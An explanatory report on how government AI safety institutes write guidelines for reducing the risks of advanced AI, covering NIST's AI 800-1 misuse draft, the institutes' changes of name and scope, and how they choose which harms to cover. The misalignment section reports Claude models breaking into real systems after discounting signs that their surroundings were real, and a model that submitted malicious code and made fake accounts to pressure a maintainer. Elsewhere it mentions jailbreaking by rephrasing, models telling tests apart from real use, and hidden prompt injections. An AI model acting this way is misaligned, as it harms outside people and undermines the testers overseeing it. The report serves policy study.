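# How government AI safety institutes write guidelines for reducing the risks of advanced AI

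## What the mandate says and which bodies hold it

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI and advises on its risks, usually without any power to regulate. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore and South Korea set up theirs in 2024. The European Union's AI Office, a department of the European Commission, does similar work but has legal powers. The public knows these bodies mostly for testing new models, but they also write guidance for the companies that build and use AI on how to make serious harm less likely.

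The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. In May 2024 the institute published a strategic vision to guide its operations, as Nextgov reported in *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). In it, the institute undertook to "develop and publish risk-based mitigation guidelines". Its web page for these documents, NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), gave a fuller description, stating that the institute "develops and publishes risk-based mitigation guidelines and safety mechanisms". These were meant to help people design, develop, deploy, use and govern advanced AI responsibly.

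### What the institute promised

"Risk-based" means that the guidelines should call for more protection when a system could do more harm. The institute particularly had the most advanced systems in mind.

It also promised to deal with both existing harms and emerging risks, which is difficult because the two call for different evidence. Fraud with cloned voices has victims and police reports, so someone writing a guideline can count cases and check whether a measure reduces them. There are no cases to count for an emerging risk such as a pandemic that AI helps to cause, so the writer has to rely on laboratory tests and expert judgement. The institute has since narrowed the range of risks it covers.

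The listed stages run from design to governance, so the guidelines concern many organizations besides the AI laboratories. For example, a hospital that offers patients a chatbot decides how to deploy it, even though a laboratory designed and trained the underlying model. The mandate also covers "safety mechanisms", which are tools and techniques that the institute meant to draw from its own research. To develop them, it needed engineers and access to models as well as people who can draft guidelines.

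The same strategic vision lists the absence of scientifically established mitigations among the problems to solve. The institute had therefore promised to recommend measures before anyone had properly shown which ones work. Had it waited for the science, developers would have gone on releasing models and improvising their own protections. It chose instead to publish current good practice as a draft, ask for objections and revise. The document on its guidelines page, about the deliberate misuse of powerful models, had reached a second public draft by January 2025. The risk of publishing early is that companies and lawmakers will come to treat provisional advice as settled.

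### Terms

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide from 2023, defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. In the simplest case one multiplies the two:

risk = probability of the harm × severity of the harm

A mitigation is any measure that lowers either factor. A safeguard is a mitigation in or around the AI system, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering what users type, or limiting who gets access. A bank that holds large transfers for a day mitigates AI-assisted fraud, but the delay is not a safeguard in this sense, because it leaves the AI system unchanged.

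Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, and marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what people could already do with other tools. Suppose an unprotected model would lead to 40 successful frauds a year at $10,000 each, an expected loss of $400,000. A filter that stops 30 of these frauds leaves a residual risk of $100,000. Now suppose criminals would have managed 25 of the original 40 anyway, with search engines and older models. The marginal risk of the unprotected model is then the other 15 frauds, or $150,000. Nobody has frequencies like these for rare catastrophes, so multiplying frequency by loss mostly helps people organise their judgement.

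People disagree about whether guidelines should count a model's total risk or only its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing tools. Supporters of marginal risk argue that it makes little sense to restrict a model for repeating what any library holds. Critics respond that each released model joins the "other tools" against which people judge the next one, so many small additions can each pass while the total grows large. Marginal risk has nonetheless become central to American work. The newest draft from the US body, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers how to measure uplift, the added ability a model gives its users.

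A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so the models the term covers change as the technology improves. The US drafts mostly use a narrower term, dual-use foundation model, which comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The definition covers models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's examples are making it easier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added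 safeguards against such uses, so the definition does not measure the risk that remains after mitigation.

An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and alter. This matters for guidelines because a company that serves a model from its own computers can filter requests, ban users or withdraw the model, but it loses these controls once the weights are public. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the filters and retrain the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

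A guideline differs from a technical standard and from a regulation. A guideline is a published recommendation that binds nobody unless a law, a contract or a regulator gives it force. An agency can write one alone and change it within months. A technical standard comes out of a formal consensus process, usually among companies and other experts, and is precise enough for an auditor to check a product against it. Industry leads that work in the United States, and a 2026 NIST report refers to the country's "private sector-led approach" to standards. A regulation is law and carries penalties. For example, a guideline might recommend testing a model for misuse before release, a standard would specify how to run the test so that two laboratories get comparable results, and a regulation would require the company to run it and allow a fine if it does not. In the 2023 order, Biden asked for guidelines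 "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards", on the assumption that guidelines could lead to standards.

### From the 2023 order to CAISSI

The mandate came from that order. In section 4.1, Biden gave the secretary of commerce, acting through the director of NIST, 270 days to establish guidelines for safe, secure and trustworthy AI. NIST was to write companion documents on generative AI for two of its existing frameworks, one on AI risk and one on secure software, and to start work on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating dangerous capabilities, for instance in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also had to write guidelines for red-teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws), including guidelines on assessing and managing the safety of dual-use foundation models. Those last guidelines are the closest precedent for the sentence in the strategic vision.

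The instruction went to the Commerce Department and NIST. The department then created the institute in November 2023 to support the work, as Nextgov reported, so the institute received its task indirectly. The 270-day deadline fell on 26 July 2024, and NIST created the guidelines page two days earlier.

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the order, one of 78 orders and memoranda listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). This did not by itself cancel anything NIST had written, but Trump told two senior White House officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. Three days later he signed a second order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According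 to the notes to the U.S. Code, it requires officials to suspend, revise or rescind actions under the 2023 order that conflict with the new policy. The institute had updated its page on 17 January and was taking comments on the second draft of the misuse guidelines until 15 March, so for most of the comment period nobody outside government could know whether the guidelines would be kept.

NIST could keep writing guidelines because its authority to do so had never come from the order alone. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 had already given the agency a standing duty to advance guidelines and standards for AI and to support a framework for mitigating its risks. An executive order can set deadlines and priorities within that duty, and a later president can withdraw them, but only Congress can repeal the duty. The institute had no such protection, and its name and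 tasks have changed with the administration.

In late May 2025, Axios reported on a draft press release that renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership and kept its responsibilities largely the same (*AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, 2025). In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre stayed within NIST, which described it in a notice as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy, noted that the centre's priorities had also changed. A year later, NIST removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, the group of outside organisations that helps with guidelines and standards. According to The National (2026), NIST said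 that the new name reflected wider goals, including innovation and adoption.

The latest change came on 29 September 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). SI means whatever US law already defines as AI, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set, such as a film recommender. The official term is therefore broader than researchers' "superintelligence", which normally means AI far beyond human ability. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, got 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old term.

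By the next afternoon, NIST had retitled its general page on AI, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence* (2017). By October the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, was calling the former institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Anyone following the American guidelines therefore has to search for the institute under three names and for its subject under both "AI" and "super intelligence".

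### What survives of the 2024 wording

NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's current tasks. CAISSI is still to work with the rest of NIST on guidelines and best practices "to measure and improve the security of SI systems", and to help industry develop voluntary standards. Improving security is a form of mitigation, though it covers less than the 2024 mandate on safety. The centre also remains responsible for testing models, through voluntary agreements with developers, for capabilities that may endanger national security.

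The task list leaves out the rest of the mandate sentence, including "risk-based", "safety mechanisms" and any mention of responsible use or governance. The 2024 text paired existing harms with emerging risks, but CAISI is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre also has duties that were not in the mandate sentence, such as assessing foreign AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. That last duty will make it harder for the centre to write guidance that foreign regulators might turn into rules, even where the technical content is good.

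Its publications have shifted in the same direction. The recent titles that NIST lists are mostly about measurement. They cover the statistics of model evaluations, the monitoring of systems after release, and uplift, and the uplift publication is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. An earlier NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers standardised tests that run without human graders. This work is relevant to mitigation because developers cannot choose safeguards in proportion to a risk they cannot measure, but it does not tell them which safeguards to use. The clearest exception is a set of ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents that go out of control, which NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued in October 2026 (Townsend, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, 2026).

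Part of the old mandate has also moved from NIST to the NSA. Safeguards in proportion to risk require someone to decide which systems are the most advanced. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI innovation and security, which the Congressional Research Service summarises in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under the order's voluntary framework for developers, the NSA uses a secret benchmark to judge which models count as frontier models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. A developer can ask in advance whether a model is likely to qualify, but cannot check the answer against a published rule, as it could with a NIST guideline.

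### The same job in other countries

The institutes cooperate through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Their legal status varies considerably.

| Body | Legal basis | Power to compel | Kind of guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: CAISSI | NIST's duties under the 2020 Act; the Commerce Department created the body itself | None; voluntary agreements with developers | Draft guidelines and evaluation practices |
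| United Kingdom: AI Security Institute | No statute of its own; part of the science and technology ministry | None; voluntary access to models | Research, test results, testing tools and advice on evaluating safeguards |
| European Union: AI Office | A Commission decision of 2024 and the AI Act | The Commission can demand information, evaluate models, order measures and fine providers of general-purpose models | A code of practice and official guidelines on the Act |
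| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Government decision; housed in a public IT agency | None | Guides to safety evaluation and red-teaming |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for it | None of its own; the science ministry can investigate and fine | Evaluation methods and research; the ministry issues guidelines under the Act |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Government designation of a university research centre | None | Research and testing methods; a separate government agency publishes governance frameworks |

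The EU is an exception because its code of practice is voluntary but the underlying duties in the AI Act are binding. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, and one that declines has to show compliance some other way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. South Korea also has a binding law, but there the institute does the technical work and the ministry enforces the law.

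A statute gives a body some protection against a change of government. Europe's legislators can amend the AI Act, but no single official can revoke it the way Trump revoked the 2023 order. A statute also makes guidelines harder to write, because wording that may decide whether a company is fined attracts more lawyers and lobbying than a tentative recommendation does. The American and British bodies can publish a half-finished idea and withdraw it a few months later with little harm, which was useful in 2024, when little was known about mitigations. But they depend on the goodwill of the companies they advise, both for access to models and for any attention to their advice.

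## Choosing which harms to cover

Drafters have to decide which harms a guideline will cover before they write any recommendations. The 2024 mandate did little to narrow the choice because it covered both existing harms and emerging risks, and drafters can't ask companies for everything at once in a voluntary document. The choice also largely determines what evidence they can cite, and therefore how firmly they can recommend anything.

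### Harms with a record and harms without one

Existing harms include fraud, biased decisions about jobs or loans, sexual images made without the subject's consent, and false output that someone acts on. Drafters can count cases of these harms, and often a regulator already has a test they can borrow. In 1978, US agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring under which they generally took it as evidence of discrimination if one group's selection rate was below four fifths of the most successful group's rate. If screening software passes 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.6, which is below the 0.8 threshold. A guideline can tell employers to calculate this ratio before using the software and regularly afterwards, and anyone can check whether they did.

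Even for these harms, the data is incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the science with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It found many documented cases of AI-assisted scams, blackmail and intimate images, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

Emerging risks include AI models helping people carry out biological, chemical or large cyber attacks, and humans losing control of AI systems. For the worst of these, drafters have to rely on tests, expert judgement and scenarios. In a typical test, one group of novices attempts part of a dangerous task with a model's help, another group attempts it with only the internet, and researchers compare the results. The task has to be a harmless stand-in. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (U.S. AI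 Safety Institute, 2025) explains that imitating attackers realistically can be too dangerous or unethical, and that a company may not be able to match an attacker's time and resources. An attack also takes several steps, and a model may help with only a few of them. For example, someone with perfect instructions for making a pathogen still needs the materials and the laboratory skill.

Guidelines for these risks can describe a procedure but cannot guarantee a result. They can recommend that a developer test a model before release and add safeguards if the tests do not rule out serious help to novices. Several companies did this in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, when they could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. Nobody can count the attacks those safeguards prevented. The SIIA, an American software industry association, wanted the US institute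 to admit such limits openly and suggested labelling practices "aspirational" wherever no technical guidance for them existed. The label would be accurate, but a reluctant company could use it to decide which practices to skip.

Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence as uneven. The first two columns below summarise their findings, which are based on work published before December 2025. The third column gives the kind of request that such evidence can support.

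| Harm | Evidence at the end of 2025 | What a guideline can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent | Many documented cases, little data on frequency or severity | Specific measures, which developers can check against counts of cases |
| Cyberattacks | Strong test results and known use by criminals and state-linked groups | Tests of hacking ability and monitoring for real misuse |
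| Biological and chemical weapons | Laboratory tests; unclear how far material obstacles still hold people back | Tests before release, with extra safeguards where the results leave doubt |
| Loss of human control | Tests and theory; models had become better at telling tests from real use | Tests, limits on what a model can reach and plans for stopping it |
| Effects on jobs and on people's independent judgement | Early and mixed findings | Little from developers; mainly research and public policy |

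Drafters face what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. A voluntary guideline eases the dilemma somewhat because an agency can easily withdraw it, but only if someone reviews it later.

Biological risk shows how quickly such a check can become necessary. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, usually called AI 600-1, cited research in which language models gave little help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered. Within about a year, developers were adding safeguards because they could no longer be confident of that. The evidence on cyber risk has changed even more. In 2024 NIST cited reports that language models could find and exploit some software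 flaws. By the end of 2025 an AI agent had found 77% of the flaws in real software in one competition, and criminal groups were using general-purpose AI in their operations. A drafter who classed cyberattacks as "emerging" in 2024 would have had to reclassify them by 2026.

### The criteria

The British AI Security Institute's criteria for choosing research topics work for guidelines too. Its *Our Research Agenda* gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and to risks that the most advanced AI especially worsens. It also favours problems that a government-backed research organisation is best placed to solve. A drafter also has to consider how likely the harm is, how good the evidence is, whether another agency already covers the harm, and whether publishing the details would help attackers.

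Multiplying severity by likelihood is an unreliable way to rank catastrophes against more common harms. Suppose AI contributes to 10,000 frauds a year at $10,000 each, a loss of $100 million, and also adds a yearly chance of one in 10,000 of a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss from the pandemic is $1 billion a year, ten times the loss from fraud. If the chance is really one in a million, the expected loss is $10 million, a tenth of the loss from fraud. Informed people can easily disagree by that much about the likelihood of something that has never happened, so they could use the same method and rank the two harms differently. A better reason for putting catastrophes first is that governments cannot undo a pandemic, whereas they can compensate victims of fraud.

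A document may focus on the risks with the most evidence or on those that are least understood. NIST limited AI 600-1 to risks with an existing empirical basis and left out speculative ones that future systems might bring. Bengio and colleagues concentrated on emerging risks because scientists understand them least. Both choices suit their readers. Companies want to know that a problem is real before they spend money on a recommendation, while governments benefit most from a scientific review of the questions they know least about.

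Institutes can more easily establish whether another agency covers a harm. Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US institute, said in a CSIS interview, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), that regulators could use their existing powers to deal with AI in lending and employment decisions, while the institute concentrated on the underlying frontier models. However, one body may have the legal powers and another the technical knowledge. A financial regulator can fine a bank for discriminating against borrowers, but it may never learn how the developer of the bank's model trained it.

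A government institute's special access matters most for weapons. In slides for an advisory committee, NIST (2026) described a task force that the US centre chairs, with members from the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and the Departments of War, Energy and Homeland Security. Judging whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent requires people from agencies like these, and often security clearances. An AI institute has no such advantage in ordinary fraud, where banks and consumer agencies see far more cases.

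Publishing detailed guidelines can help attackers. If a guideline names the step in making a pathogen that a model must never assist with, attackers learn which step is hard. The AI Security Institute lists "dual-use science", meaning research with both beneficial and harmful applications, among its subjects but gives no details of that work. A drafter can publish the general procedure and share the sensitive parts privately with developers, but outside researchers and small companies then have to trust some of the guidance without being able to check it.

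### How NIST and others divided the field

In 2024 NIST spread the harms over two documents. AI 600-1, published in final form that July, applies the agency's general risk framework to generative AI, for use by organisations in any sector. It covers twelve risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- confabulation, or falsehoods that a model states with confidence;
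- dangerous, violent or hateful content;
- loss of privacy;
- environmental damage;
- harmful bias, and output that is too uniform;
- poor interaction between people and AI, such as excessive trust;
- false or misleading information spread at scale;
- cyberattacks, including attacks on the AI system itself;
- infringement of intellectual property;
- obscene or abusive content, including sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults;
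- components from suppliers that nobody can trace or has properly checked.

The evidence behind these entries varies widely. On abusive images, NIST could point to hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in several widely used training datasets. On the environment, it cited an estimate that training one language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights between San Francisco and New York, but noted that there was no agreed method for making such estimates. Bias was difficult to define as a harm, because a chatbot may serve speakers of a minority language worse than English speakers and still leave them better off than they would be without it. NIST therefore chose examples in which an AI system had left someone worse off than they would have been without AI.

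Guidelines may list a harm without giving advice on it. The public working group behind AI 600-1 considered only governance, the origin of content, testing before release and the disclosure of incidents, and the suggested actions mostly address those subjects. These actions are better suited to confabulation, which a company can test for, than to environmental damage.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's own draft, AI 800-1, covers a narrower subject, the deliberate misuse of foundation models to harm public safety or national security. It mainly addresses the companies that first develop such models. The two documents overlap, because the draft covers sexual images as well as weapons and cyberattacks. The main difference is whether someone intends the harm. If a hospital's system invents part of a patient's history and a doctor prescribes the wrong drug as a result, only AI 600-1 applies, because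 the harm is accidental. For risks outside the draft's scope, the institute referred readers to AI 600-1 and other documents.

If an official guideline covers only some harms, a reader such as a company's lawyer may wrongly conclude that the government does not expect the company to address the others. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, accepted that one document could not practically cover every risk (CDT, 2025). It emphasised, as the institute had, that leaving a risk out should not deter developers from dealing with it. It is easy to include a sentence saying this, but a pointer to a document that does cover the risk is more useful.

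Japan and Singapore each cover a wide range of harms in a single document. The Japanese institute's guide to evaluating AI safety, from September 2024, has ten headings, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, security and data quality. Singapore's governance framework for generative AI, from May 2024, has nine, from accountability and incident reporting to the use of AI for the public good. This breadth suits their readers, most of whom build products with other companies' models and worry more about a chatbot being rude or biased than about it helping someone make nerve agents. Neither document covers weapons in nearly as much detail as the American draft.

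### The narrowing of 2025

When Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, set up the UK institute in 2023, he wanted it to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, as The Independent recalled. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the next government, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It still covered existing harms that are crimes, such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

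Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the focus on serious risks with security implications. The research agenda published under that name largely supports the claim of continuity. Besides cyber, scientific and criminal misuse, the AI Security Institute still lists autonomous systems, the manipulation of people by AI, and the effects of widespread AI on the economy and society, but it no longer lists bias.

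The American change followed on 3 June 2025, with a sharper political tone. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The same statement introduced the centre's focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

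"Demonstrable" is an odd word for that list, and a drafter who applied it literally would write quite a different document. If it means that the harm has already happened, fraud and biased hiring qualify more easily than an AI-assisted biological attack. If it means that a laboratory test can show the risk convincingly, biological risk qualifies, but so do many others, including models that deceive their users. The examples make more sense as a list of threats to national security.

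In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration also called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its general risk framework. In March 2026, NIST still listed the revised framework as a future task. The instruction covers only the framework, but three of the twelve risks in the AI 600-1 profile (bias, false information and environmental damage) concern much the same topics. NIST's information technology laboratory, which is separate from the centre, continues some work on existing harms. For example, it is developing a benchmark for the tools forensic examiners use to detect deepfakes.

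Reactions to both changes were divided. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said he was "deeply concerned" in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In the United States, Carvao (2025) argued that the renaming marked a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", in a statement that MacKenzie published for the group. Carson was right about the testing of dangerous capabilities, which continued, but Carvao's criticism describes the wider mandate better, since the centre's new task list no longer mentions responsible use.

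### Narrow or broad

One argument for a narrow scope is that few experts understand both language models and pathogens, and fewer still work for governments. If they spend their time on bias, which courts, regulators and universities already study, they have less time for risks that hardly anyone else can examine. Kelly made a related point in the CSIS interview, calling the protection of national security and public safety "a pretty core government function". A narrow scope may also help an institute survive a change of government, because people disagree far more about what counts as misinformation than about whether a chatbot should help make nerve gas.

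Supporters of a broader scope can reply that existing regulators see less of the models than the institute does. NIST warned in AI 600-1 that foundation models can become single points of failure, spreading bias to every product built on them. A regulator that investigates one employer at a time will be slow to find a flaw in a product that thousands of employers have bought from the same developer. The British announcement also did not name another body to take over the work on bias.

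Another argument for covering a broad range of harms is that common misuse provides more evidence about safeguards than rare misuse does. People get around a model's restrictions in much the same way whatever they want from it. They rephrase the request until the model complies, and NIST noted that this problem affects hateful content, private data, abusive images and weapons information. A developer that sees thousands of attempts to make sexual images can learn which safeguards fail, and some of the lessons will apply to biological misuse. An institute that stops looking at everyday harms loses much of its best evidence about mitigations.

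But an institute can collect that evidence without writing guidelines on every harm. The AI Security Institute uses a large set of questions on subjects such as embezzlement to test whether models refuse criminal requests, and tells developers about the gaps it finds. Broad documents also get long. The suggested actions in AI 600-1 take up about 35 pages, and a small company may well struggle to tell which matter most.

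A narrow guideline is reasonable as long as somebody else covers the harms it omits. Bengio and colleagues also narrowed their review, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the previous edition had covered. They described their work as complementing broader assessments, such as that of a United Nations scientific panel. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites the preliminary report that the panel issued on 1 July 2026. The US institute similarly referred readers to AI 600-1, but this approach depends on NIST keeping that broader document intact. In Britain, bias is left to general regulators of equality and data protection, which do not test frontier models before release.

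### Harm without a malicious user

Guidance on misuse deals with harm caused by people with bad intentions. A model can also do harm by pursuing aims that neither its developers nor its users intended, which researchers call misalignment. In its *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, accepted that the first draft of AI 800-1 achieved its purpose. But the group called misalignment "equally important" and urged NIST to extend the document or write a parallel one.

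Neither of NIST's two documents had a proper place for misalignment or loss of control, even though the official definition of a dual-use foundation model mentions models that evade human control through deception. NIST had excluded speculative future risks from AI 600-1, and the US institute had limited its draft to deliberate misuse. The British institute did study loss of control, and built a set of 50 tasks to test whether AI systems could copy themselves across the internet.

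Two arguments for the American choice were reasonable in 2024. There was little evidence of serious misalignment outside experiments, and some protections against misuse, such as guarding a model's weights and monitoring its activity, also work against misalignment. Other protections, such as banning malicious users, don't help when a model causes harm without one. The first argument still had support in February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, meaning AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

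Incidents in 2026 changed the evidence. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real, and judged the behaviour misaligned. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute, which had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test, reported in October that no harm had resulted. It then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but the rate of attacks did not fall.

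No malicious user was involved in these cases, so guidance on misuse would not have covered them. They refuted the argument that misalignment was too speculative for a guideline, and they meet the American standard of a "demonstrable" risk better than AI-assisted biological weapons do. They are weaker evidence of how bad misalignment could become, because testers had assigned the models hacking tasks and none of the incidents amounted to loss of control as Bengio and colleagues use the term.

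US agencies have since covered the subject in official guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's rules or safeguards. The definition excludes cases in which an attacker has hijacked the agent, for instance with commands hidden in a web page. If an agent copies confidential files to an outside server, this can therefore count as misuse or as a control incident, depending on whether an attacker hijacked the agent. Investigators may need to search the agent's records for hidden instructions before they know which guidance applies.

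## How one guideline is built: the US draft on misuse of AI models

The second public draft of NIST AI 800-1, from January 2025, is the fullest attempt to turn the 2024 mandate into a working document. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote the main guidance for developers and included shorter advice for others, such as cloud providers and app stores. The main text is about 20 pages, and five appendices with most of the technical detail add nearly 40 more.

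### Objectives, practices, recommendations and records

The main text has four layers. The first layer is seven objectives, which are outcomes a developer should aim for, such as measuring the risk of misuse before release. The institute then suggests 20 practices for reaching these objectives. Each practice comes with recommendations, more than 90 in all, about details that often decide whether the practice works, and with a list of records the developer could keep or share to show what it did.

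For example, one practice under Objective 4 is to have a red team attack the model's safeguards. The institute recommends giving the team at least as much information about the model as a real attacker would have, because a team that knows less may fail where an attacker would succeed. The records of the test include the team's goal, expertise, time and level of access, along with a summary of the results. If the attack failed, readers can tell from the records how skilled the team was and how long it tried.

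This structure lets the institute set firm aims while leaving developers some choice of methods. A developer can replace a suggested practice with another, provided it keeps similar records and explains why its own method works at least as well. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group in Washington, praised the first draft for naming suitable documentation under every practice. Records are especially important in a voluntary guideline because no inspector checks compliance, but the developer decides how many of them to share.

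| Objective | When | Evidence that the developer did it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | Before training | A list of threats, a risk assessment for each, and a comparison of past forecasts with what happened |
| 2. Plan to manage the risk | Before training, with later updates | The planned mitigations, reasons for thinking them adequate, and steps to take if they are not |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorised access | Before training and for as long as secrecy matters | A summary of security measures and the results of trial break-ins |
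| 4. Measure the risk | During and after training, and again in the finished product | Results, red-team reports, and test descriptions detailed enough for someone to repeat the tests |
| 5. Mitigate the risk | Before each release | The safeguards, evidence that they work, and the reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable |
| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | After release | A summary of the monitoring, an incident procedure, and policies for outside researchers |
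| 7. Disclose practices | Regularly, for instance with each major version | A public report and a description of how the company reports incidents |

The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the added detail on timing. Timing matters to developers because some of these tasks are useless if done late.

### Before training

Objective 1 starts with forecasting because developers cannot test a model that does not exist yet. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests looking at "proxy models", existing models with similar abilities, preferably ones that many people use and researchers have studied. If criminals already misuse a weaker model for phishing, the developer should expect them to misuse the new one in the same way. The developer should also record how uncertain its forecast is and test more often during training if it cannot rule out dangerous abilities.

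The developer then writes threat profiles, which describe who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and what harm would follow. The same ability may need several profiles. For example, a criminal gang and a foreign intelligence service might both want to use a model to find software flaws, but they would have different targets and resources.

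For each profile, the developer estimates the model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond the tools attackers already have, including other AI models. The estimate should also account for obstacles outside the model, such as controls on dangerous materials. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the institute put more emphasis on marginal risk throughout the second draft.

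The institute asks developers to update their estimates when circumstances change, but not to track the total risk added over time, so the objection that many small increases can add up still applies. It usefully suggests comparing earlier predictions with the actual effects of earlier models. A developer that has repeatedly underestimated misuse should be sceptical of its next forecast.

Objective 2 is to make a plan. The developer matches each expected ability with mitigations, weighs their benefits and drawbacks, and writes down why they should be sufficient. It also sets out how it will decide whether to release the model, and what it will do if the mitigations prove too weak in tests. These decisions are much easier to agree on before training, because a company that has already paid for a model and announced a launch date will be reluctant to delay it.

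Objective 3 mainly concerns theft of the model's weights. The institute distinguishes this unauthorised access from unauthorised use, such as when a customer with an ordinary account tricks the model into giving forbidden answers. Theft is usually worse, because the developer loses the same controls it would lose by publishing the weights. The developer should work out who might want the weights and how capable they are. It should also consider the risk from its own employees and, where relevant, have specialists try to break in. The draft suggests limiting who can reach the weights, requiring two people to approve access, and preventing large transfers of data out of the network. The developer should also guard against extraction attacks, in which someone reconstructs part of a model from its answers.

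The institute's firmest instruction here is that, if preventing misuse depends on keeping a model secret, the company should develop the model only after sufficiently reducing the risk of theft. If that risk later rises, the company should adjust or halt development. Protection is needed before release because thieves can take the weights during training.

The institute adds "if necessary" to this objective because not every model is worth guarding so closely. A developer that intends to publish a model's weights still has a reason to guard them until testing is complete, because it may decide not to publish after seeing the results.

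### Testing and the decision on release

Under Objective 4, developers test for dangerous abilities during training, after training and again once the model is part of a product. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests starting with quick automated tests and moving on to slower, more precise ones if the results are worrying or unclear. Quick tests are good for ruling out dangerous abilities. A model that cannot find an obvious flaw in a ten-line program is unlikely to be able to break into a bank's computer systems, but finding the flaw does not show that a model could.

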